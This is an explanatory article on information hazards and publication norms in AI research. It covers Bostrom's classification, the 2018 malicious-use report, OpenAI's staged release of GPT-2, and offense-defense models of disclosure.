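# When should dangerous AI research be published? Publication norms and information hazards

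## How can a true research finding be dangerous?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Most research findings do good or have little effect. A few could help someone make a weapon, break into computer systems or deceive people on a large scale, and in artificial intelligence (AI) some findings could also speed up the development of powerful systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Researchers who reach such a finding have to choose whether to publish it, delay publication, share it with a few people or keep it to themselves. Publication norms are shared expectations, formal or informal, about what researchers should share, when, in what detail and with whom.

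Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. In 2001, an Australian group looking for a way to control mouse populations added a gene that alters the immune response to the mousepox virus. The modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the fear that the same change could allow smallpox to overcome its vaccine. Experts could accept the result and still disagree about what people would do with it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) recounts that some experts thought the paper endangered society and should not have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

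Research whose results can be used for both good and harm is usually called dual-use research, and much of ordinary science fits that description. Knowing how a common drug works helps doctors, but it could also help someone alter a germ so that the drug fails. In AI, Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) uses voice cloning as its running example. Voice cloning can be used for translation and audio editing, but also for scams, political propaganda and market manipulation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) extends the biologists' debate about dual-use research to AI systems that do science themselves. It argues that these systems could produce new knowledge so fast that the spread of dangerous information becomes irreversible.

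### Bostrom's definition and classification

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard definition of an information hazard: any risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

Information hazards arise from true information, which distinguishes them from misinformation. False claims also do harm, for instance when they persuade people that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but the remedy is to correct them. A true finding has no such remedy, and withholding it loses whatever good the knowledge would have done. When a scammer calls in a cloned voice, the call is deceptive, but the information hazard is the accurate paper that explains how to clone the voice.

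An information hazard is also only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, pointed out in a 2020 explainer that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe.

Bostrom classifies these hazards by what the information does and by how it travels, and he distinguishes six ways it can travel. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Ovadya and Whittlestone's AI equivalents include the training data or code for harmful software. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will replicate it. If an AI company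 revealed that a certain broad way of training had made its models far better at planning, a well-funded rival could probably work out the rest.

An attention hazard is the risk that drawing attention to information will cause harm, even if the information is already public. There are countless ways to do damage, and an adversary must search for the effective ones, so anyone who singles out a potent one shortens the search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) applies the term to its own finding that language models could enable people with limited training in the life sciences to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The paper reports aggregated results without operational detail. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) raises a similar concern about sensitive information buried among millions of files in a public archive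 of research papers, since a study that makes the information searchable lets more people find it.

The other three modes matter less for AI papers. A template hazard arises when others copy a process, an organizational structure or a role model. For example, competitors might copy how an AI company divides research between its staff and its AI agents if the company let them see it. A signaling hazard arises when an action reveals something hidden about whoever takes it. A company that abruptly stops publishing on one topic may suggest to its rivals that it has found something there. An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation, since a vivid account can cause harmful states of mind that a dry one would not. This is a bigger concern for demonstration videos than for technical reports.

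Bostrom's grouping by effect runs well beyond science and security, as his own examples make plain.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | An enemy or competitor gains strength, or knowledge makes its holder a target | A burglar learns when the owners will be home |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Information upsets shared expectations or gives one party to a deal an advantage | Sellers of used cars know more than buyers, so owners of good cars stop selling |
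| Risks of irrationality and error | Information misleads, distracts or tempts people | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid account of a fine wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Knowing spoils something that depends on not knowing | A film review gives away the ending |
| Risks from information technology systems | Inputs disrupt a system, or a working system serves a harmful purpose | A government inherits a vast database on its citizens and turns it against them |
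| Risks from development | Progress in a field leads to capabilities with bad consequences | Basic work in particle physics lays the ground for the atomic bomb |

Among information technology hazards, Bostrom also lists the "artificial intelligence hazard", a threat that comes from a program's own cognitive sophistication. He does not generally treat such a program as an information hazard, but the research that leads to it can be a type of information hazard called a development hazard, like research that leads to any other dangerous technology.

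### Misuse and acceleration

AI researchers use "infohazard", short for "information hazard", for two different harms. One is misuse, where a finding helps someone who means to do damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "information hazards" in this sense when it explains why evidence on AI and weapons is thin. Researchers who test whether AI helps people develop biological or chemical weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security laws and international treaties. They often study harmless stand-ins instead, such as how much an AI system helps someone culture low-risk bacteria.

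The other harm is acceleration. Well-meaning engineers use a finding to make AI systems more capable, and powerful systems arrive before anyone has learned to control them. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, the internal rulebook of an AI safety company, covers only hazards of this kind. It applies to "direct infohazards related to AGI Capabilities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the breadth of human ability. When Conjecture presented the policy to other researchers, it urged every organization that trains large models to be extremely cautious about advancing capabilities and shortening the time left before AGI.

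Bostrom had described a military version of the same worry. A country with a comfortable lead in weapons might gain little from inventing the next generation, because its secrets leak, its rivals catch up, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. However, his category of development hazards covers some misuse as well as acceleration. It includes technologies that many different groups could abuse, because that danger does not depend on any particular existing enemy.

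The two harms call for different precautions. Removing the laboratory steps from a biology paper hinders a novice with bad intentions, but removing the code from a paper on more efficient training may hardly slow a leading AI company, whose engineers need only the idea. People also disagree more about acceleration. Almost everyone would count a terrorist attack as a harm, but not everyone thinks that faster AI progress is one, or that it outweighs the value of openness. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* acknowledges that faster progress on language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, would attract investment and leave less time to react to risks. It still supports sharing what researchers know about the abilities and limits of AI models, and tentatively concludes that improving the design of such agents does more good than harm.

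Some people use "infohazard" only for information that hurts the person who learns it, such as a spoiler. Convergence Analysis calls this a misunderstanding, since harm to the knower is only part of what Bostrom defined, and not the most worrying part. A separate word for the rest, "exfohazard", came from a July 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, defines it as information that is not dangerous for individuals to know but becomes dangerous if widely known, and gives insights into AI capabilities as the chief example. The genetic sequence of smallpox would also qualify. The distinction is useful because the reader of an exfohazard feels no harm and so has no selfish reason to avoid it or keep quiet about it.

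### The parts of a finding

A research result is rarely a single thing that its authors must either release or suppress. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that treating the choice as a binary one has polarized the debate, and they set out a menu of what a team might release. Drawing on their menu and on Bostrom's modes, one can separate at least seven things to withhold:

- the fact that the result exists, since proof that something is possible can set others looking for it;
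- the general idea behind it;
- the method, in the detail that a competent reader would need to repeat the work;
- the code;
- the data, including any examples that proved effective;
- the trained model, which others could run or adapt;
- the publicity, meaning the press releases, interviews and demonstrations that bring a paper to people who would never have read it.

Authors can also leave out their suggestions for harmful uses. When to release each part, and to whom, are further choices.

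Different parts of a research release help different adversaries. Ovadya and Whittlestone add the term "product hazard" to Bostrom's list, meaning software that people can use directly for harm, and they expect it to attract adversaries with minimal skill or weak motives. Data and code help adversaries who have some technical ability but lack high-quality researchers. Publicity reaches people who had not realized that a new technology could serve their ends. A team that publishes its idea but withholds its code therefore hinders amateurs much more than experts.

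*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people manipulate the answers of AI search tools by planting material online. The researchers published their measurements, reasoning that defenders need them and that manipulators can already buy the know-how. They withheld the templates for generating content and any other tools that would make manipulation easier.

Hiding the existence of a result is the hardest of these to reconcile with accountability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a scale of disclosure levels. At one level, researchers announce immediately that they are withholding material and explain why, then release it once the risk has fallen. The announcement lets outsiders challenge the decision to withhold, but adversaries also learn from it that there is something to find. Bostrom warns that people who discover an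 attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

### Does the label cover too much?

Taken literally, Bostrom's definition is very broad. It covers a job applicant's knowledge, which can hurt the chances of rival candidates, and a criminal's whereabouts, which the police might learn. It also covers an AI system's failed safety test, because the news could drive away the company's customers. If people treat the term "information hazard" as a reason for secrecy, almost any institution can use it to withhold almost anything.

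Bostrom catalogued risks and did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He writes that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though no hazard existed, and he notes that policies of restricting information "have often served special interests". He even suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could wear away fragile norms of truthful reporting. So he did not intend the label to settle whether a finding should be withheld. People do use it that way, though, and Navaie warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity".

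The label can also restrict people who do not believe in the danger. Ruthenis asks researchers to keep a secret that a colleague considers hazardous even if they think the colleague is wrong, since nobody knows whose picture of AI risk is correct. He then imagines a stranger declaring that birds are an exfohazard and that nobody may mention them again. To avoid having to comply, he exempts anything that people already knew or later discover for themselves. This exemption does not help researchers judge whether a colleague's unfamiliar secret is dangerous.

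*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, defines a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern". This is an information hazard that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", and whose misuse could seriously endanger public health, plant and animal life, the environment, military equipment or national security on a wide scale. The framework treats this definition as synonymous with the one the US government adopted in May 2024 for dual-use research of concern, the category of life-science research it singles out for oversight. A scoring procedure then grades how serious a hazard is. An embarrassing test result, a film spoiler or information that leads to a lost sale would not normally meet the definition.

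Lewis and colleagues see no "bright lines" around dangerous biology. They note that the 2014 US policy, which covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of regulated organisms, could miss hazardous work that fell outside it. They consider information highly hazardous only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, one piece matters less while many others remain unknown, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. It also matters who could use the information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

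Under these tests, anyone who calls a finding hazardous must name a harm, who would likely cause it, and what difference publication would make. Navaie would have researchers write much of this down before they restrict anything. That is better than just calling a finding hazardous, because other people can dispute a specific claim. But people can still misjudge a hazard when they apply the tests, and Lewis and colleagues themselves advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, which again favors secrecy.

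One of their own cases shows how that can go wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they withheld the genetic sequence because no treatment was known. A lethal toxin without an antidote would satisfy almost any narrow definition. Yet when other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence had limited how many groups could develop a treatment or discover that the alarm was mistaken.

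Research that speeds up AI progress fits the narrower definitions badly. A more efficient way to train AI models does not threaten public health with only minor modification, because other people would first have to build a dangerous system with it. Conjecture excludes reputational and public-relations worries from its policy, which removes one obvious abuse. A commercial motive is harder to exclude, since a training method that might speed up a rival is also a trade secret worth keeping. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) questions the assumption behind strict secrecy that one genius will solve the problem of making AI safe and everyone else matters little, arguing that in most fields many people contribute to progress. The test from Lewis and colleagues that applies best here is how much a finding adds to what others already have. A company that wants to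 withhold a training method on safety grounds should be able to explain why its competitors do not know it and would not soon find it themselves.

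## Why does machine learning publish so openly, and when was that first questioned?

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, researchers publish by default. Many post their papers online before peer review, and most now share their code. The first prominent challenge to this practice on safety grounds came in 2018, when 26 authors asked in a report whether some AI findings should be published late or not at all. A year later, the AI company OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, and researchers disagreed sharply over the decision.

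### How openness became the default

Computer scientists publish mainly through selective conferences, which typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions. Researchers whose paper is rejected wait months for the next deadline, and sometimes this happens several times. They can avoid the delay by posting a preprint, a paper made public before a conference or journal accepts it. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, a free online repository that began in physics in 1991. Its moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them.

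Sutton and Gong (2017) compared the papers of 63 selective computer science conferences with arXiv's listings. The share of papers also on arXiv rose from about 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017, when it was over 60% in machine learning. At that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, authors had posted 48% of the accepted papers before learning they had been accepted. These figures are too low, because the count required identical titles and ignored authors' own websites. Follow-up work sometimes appeared before a conference had presented the original paper.

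This speed matters for hazardous findings. A journal helped decide to withhold the botulinum toxin's sequence, but a machine learning paper may be public before any editor or reviewer has seen it, so often only its authors have a chance to consider whether to publish it.

After papers became openly available, researchers increasingly shared their code and data too. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The rise began before the conferences started introducing reproducibility checklists in 2019, so formal rules cannot explain all of it. The sample leaves out any work that companies never submit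 to a conference.

Researchers also compete on benchmarks, which are shared tests with a public dataset, a scoring rule and a leaderboard. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that shared data, shared code and these competitions explain the field's fast progress better than any single invention. A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then try to improve on it. Donoho acknowledges that investment and computing power also grew enormously in the same years, which makes his claim hard to test. If he is right, anyone who worries about acceleration also has to worry about this sharing and competition.

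Researchers have personal reasons to publish as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes science as an implicit economy in which researchers put in effort in exchange for priority and reputation. Citations are the usual measure of reputation, and nobody can cite a secret result. A researcher who withholds a finding may also lose the credit to someone who publishes it first.

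### The case for openness

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the ideals behind scientific openness. He described scientists as holding their findings in common, judging claims regardless of who makes them, putting knowledge before private gain and subjecting every claim to organized skepticism. In his view, discoverers own only the recognition for their discoveries, and secrecy is the opposite of holding findings in common.

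Machine learning researchers have defended these ideals against publishers. In 2001 the editorial board of a subscription journal, *Machine Learning*, resigned and founded a free one. In April 2018, after Nature's publisher announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge its readers, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organized a boycott. Signatories pledged not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit for it. According to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), the petition went out on a Saturday and had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reported that the signatories came from industry as well as universities.

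Dietterich's main concern was for students and faculty whose universities could not afford subscriptions or authors' fees. The journal replied that it encouraged preprints and the sharing of code and data, and that spreading its costs among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. The two sides disagreed about who should pay, but neither wanted findings kept secret. One commenter under the Retraction Watch article thought the protesters had overlooked a bigger threat. Some academics had moved to companies such as Amazon and Google, where their work could become corporate property and no longer be public.

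Openness also helps researchers catch errors, since outsiders can check a result far more easily if they can rerun it. One replication effort reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. Coakley and colleagues later used those results to estimate that the reproducible share of AI papers rose from 28% to 64% in a decade, but the estimate is rough because the samples are tiny.

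Advocates of secrecy have a harder time answering the argument about power. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. A restriction meant to prevent misuse also benefits the organization that imposes it, because that organization keeps a capability its critics and competitors lack. Outsiders then can't easily judge whether the danger was real.

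### The 2018 report's proposals

Two months before the boycott, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had raised the opposite worry in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that researchers who openly share every new capability also strengthen the tools available to malicious actors. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford and examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI, for instance to automate fraudulent emails or propaganda.

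At the time, AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues asked whether security might sometimes justify withholding them too. They pointed to computer security, where researchers commonly keep a software flaw secret until the developers have had a chance to fix it. They also proposed several models for further study.

One idea in the report was to assess risks before publication. Researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to release, from a rough idea to a trained model with code and tutorials. It also described possible institutions that would delay a paper until safeguards were ready, while still crediting its authors with being first.

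Under another model, central access, people would use an AI system through a provider that kept the code private, limited how fast they could use it and banned abuse in its terms. Some workshop participants thought the resulting concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report also suggested first sharing hazardous results only with organizations that met security and ethical standards. The results would then be published if those organizations found no harm in wider release.

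Brundage and colleagues presented these as questions for research and did not recommend any outright. They asked whether risk assessment might be premature, and they expected that well-resourced attackers could steal withheld code. They also wrote that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for companies to be more secretive than necessary when their real motive is competition, and that anyone who adopts restrictions should explain them publicly.

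### GPT-2

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write the report, are also credited on OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, the post that announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

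OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It cited its Charter, a statement of principles from the previous year, in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".

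Despite the decision, anyone could read how GPT-2 worked, and OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce it. The company hoped to limit how many organizations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects between releases. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

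| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a first attempt at detecting the model's text |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organizations |
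| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Code and a tool for detecting the model's text |

Other developers caught up quickly. In August OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-size model. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers also copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, which builds language software, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar system that could write news articles.

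Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the unreleased model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge articles that GPT-2 had written and a human had selected. In one group of readers, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist texts and showed that these versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies. The other two groups, at the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied the model's biases and how easily software could detect its text.

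The final release came on November 5, the same day Synced (2019) reported it. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI went ahead with its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could replicate a language model without any release.

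OpenAI also cited a survey by its partners at Cornell, in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 on a ten-point scale, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small gain over the August version made OpenAI more willing to publish. But comparing each version only with the previous one is a weak test, because a series of small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI also released the full model without having solved the detection problem. The best detection tool caught about 95% of the model's text, whereas in August OpenAI had said that a practical system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

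### How researchers judged the experiment

Some researchers thought OpenAI had taken a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The critic Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release the day after the announcement. Its author thought few people had yet argued that case thoughtfully, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released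 the model.

Whittlestone and Ovadya, who listed release options for synthetic media, tried to explain why people disagreed so sharply about openness. They found the same conflict within the Montréal Declaration for responsible AI. One of its principles advises restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, and another says that AI research should remain open to all. A few people may value openness so highly that they reject any restriction. But Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that most disagreements come from different beliefs about how the risk of misuse compares with the risk of concentrated power, whether withholding works if others will soon publish the same thing, and whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify building new procedures now.

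This helps to explain the dispute over GPT-2. Lipton questioned whether withholding the model would work, while *The Gradient* defended the decision by pointing to the risk of misuse and the growing power of AI. Suspicion about OpenAI's motives fits the scheme less well, because two people could agree on all three points and still disagree about whether to trust the company. To address such distrust, Whittlestone and Ovadya want established processes and institutions to govern publication decisions, so that laboratories cannot cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

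OpenAI's outside partners provided only part of such a check, because OpenAI controlled their access to the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that people might suspect that auditors in a staged release are afraid of losing access if they report unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

Staged release kept some supporters, but it works only while the withheld version stays secret. In 2022, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

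The GPT-2 release showed that a company could delay a release for nine months, have outsiders study the model in the meantime and persuade some other developers to hold back too. But several groups had replicated the model within six months, so a delay may keep a capability from others only briefly. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Misuse may have been absent because the delay worked, because the fear was exaggerated or because the model was too unreliable for scammers to bother with. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

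OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, so its fears applied more to GPT-2's successors than to GPT-2. Nine months of little apparent misuse could not show whether those fears were justified, because GPT-2 often needed several attempts to write a good passage.

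## Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, several teams published similar language models and defended doing so with arguments from computer security. The Grover paper argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy offers little protection. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several months.

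In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether such arguments apply outside computer security. A publication's offense–defense balance is whether it helps people who would misuse a finding more than people who would guard against it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a finding that would help attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

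### What the balance depends on

A paper does little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Another research group might also publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If every group publishes because it assumes someone else will, the result comes out even if they would all prefer that nobody published it. The advice is hard to follow, though, because a researcher who holds back alone may not prevent anything.

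Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the research themselves, but many other attackers have no such staff. Even a group that could rebuild a system from a paper might never have thought of the idea on its own.

To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and have any money, equipment and further knowledge the attack requires. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". More people fall in this zone when only a few scientists could have made the discovery, or when ready-made attack code lets almost anyone use it.

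The same two tests apply to defenders. A warning helps them if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one, but it is redundant if a technology has one obvious misuse. Defenders may also be more able than attackers to make the discovery themselves. Companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, so they might well have found the insight without the paper.

Even a useful warning achieves little unless people work on a solution, and AI security researchers have more incentive to work on attacks than on defenses. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds that attack papers are often more numerous and more publicly rewarded, and that the field often holds defenses to a higher standard. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for hacking. In 57% of them, the authors recognized that others could misuse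 the work, but only 15% reported countermeasures.

Sometimes a weakness has no good fix, or the fix spreads too slowly to matter. In 2003, the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only fully effective fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Blaze came from computer security, where publishing a weakness usually leads to a fix.

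### Why AI differs from software security

People in computer security have also long disagreed about publishing flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the two sides. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw to force defenders to act, while supporters of responsible disclosure first give the affected company time to fix it.

Both approaches depend on someone being able to fix the flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the weakness completely. A website can apply it at once, and many programs on people's own computers update automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

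Attackers who use AI more often exploit the way people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. Warning the public helps a little, but people who learn to distrust fake messages may also come to distrust real ones.

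Software that detects AI-generated material offers a partial defense, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could first train on many of them. Detecting cloned voices on the telephone might require monitoring private calls, which would use a lot of computing power and flag many innocent conversations.

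### A simple formula

The following formula is an illustration of the reasoning, not part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework:

net harm = (1 − a)A − (1 − d)D

Publishing a finding increases harm if it enables attackers to do more harm than it enables defenders to prevent. The effect on each side depends on what that side could do with the finding and how likely it was to get the finding anyway. Attackers' skill and resources affect how much harm they could do. The amount of harm defenders could prevent depends on how much effort they put in, whether a fix is possible and how fast it spreads.

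Suppose that A is 100, D is 60 and d is 0.2. Publication then lets defenders prevent 48 more units of harm. If a is 0.7, publication also lets attackers do 30 more units of harm, so total harm falls by 18. If a is 0.3, publication lets attackers do 70 more units, so total harm rises by 22. The two effects cancel out when a is 0.52. Two reviewers could therefore agree on how dangerous a finding is and how much it would help defenders, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what attackers would learn on their own.

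Any increase in harm then has to be weighed against the finding's ordinary benefits. In the second case, publication is worthwhile if those benefits exceed 22 on the same scale. A method that also improves medical software might meet that threshold, but a tool useful only for fraud would not.

Researchers who follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about rival papers would not count the chance that another group publishes, so their value for *a* would be lower than a forecaster's. They should lower *d* too, because defenders would also have read the rival's paper.

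*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same logic to the release of AI models and adds time to it. A group's gain from a release is the usefulness of the capability to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack it on a chosen date. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes slowly and defenders find them fast. After a year without a release, attackers would have an 82% chance of still lacking the capability, and defenders would have a 22% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, attackers gain 3.7 times as much from its release as defenders do.

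Defenders can be slower to find substitutes and still gain less from a release. In another example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but the capability is five times as useful to them, so they gain slightly more. Commey also separates sophisticated attackers, who have other ways to get a capability, from opportunists, who mostly use what is freely available. A single value of *a* can't capture that difference, so a careful estimate would calculate the harm from each group and add the results.

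### Three kinds of finding

The factors point in different directions for different AI findings. This table is a rough guide, and individual cases will vary.

| | A flaw in software that updates easily | A better way to impersonate people | A biological method with no quick defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, as AI tools improve | Skilled groups might, but most scammers would not | Rarely, if discovery takes scarce expertise |
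| Could they use it? | Easily, with working attack code | Easily, with a ready-made tool | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Is a fix possible? | Usually, and often within weeks | Only in part | Sometimes not at all |
| How fast would it spread? | Quickly, through updates | Slowly, as people and companies change their habits | Slowly, because people must produce and distribute a treatment |
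| Likely effect of publishing | Less harm, once a patch is ready | Often more harm | Usually more harm |

In biology, better technology may not be enough for defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Still, publication is easier to justify if researchers can develop a treatment within a reasonable time, as some experts argued about the mousepox paper.

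Defenders also gain little from publication when understanding an attack doesn't help them stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb without showing its neighbors how to build better bunkers.

A finding can become more dangerous as others develop it. Some critics of OpenAI's caution thought GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, but later models let users specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper's whole line of research, not just the weaknesses of one system.

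### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Some AI papers describe a way to find flaws in software, not a particular flaw, and both sides can use such a method. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model that helps to predict who would gain. An attacker and a defender search the same software independently, and the defender patches whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the software has N flaws and the two sides find A and D of them, the attacker can expect to hold this many usable ones:

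usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

In this formula, A and D are numbers of discoveries, not amounts of harm. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, and if each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number then falls, returning to 1.6 when each side finds eight and reaching zero when the defender finds all ten. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can cover its whole border.

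The pattern depends on conditions that real software may not meet. The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that the defender can eventually find nearly all the existing ones. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts.

Missile defense probably does not follow the pattern. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if the attacker fires twice as many missiles and the defender fires twice as many interceptors, about twice as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result offers no assurance about either.

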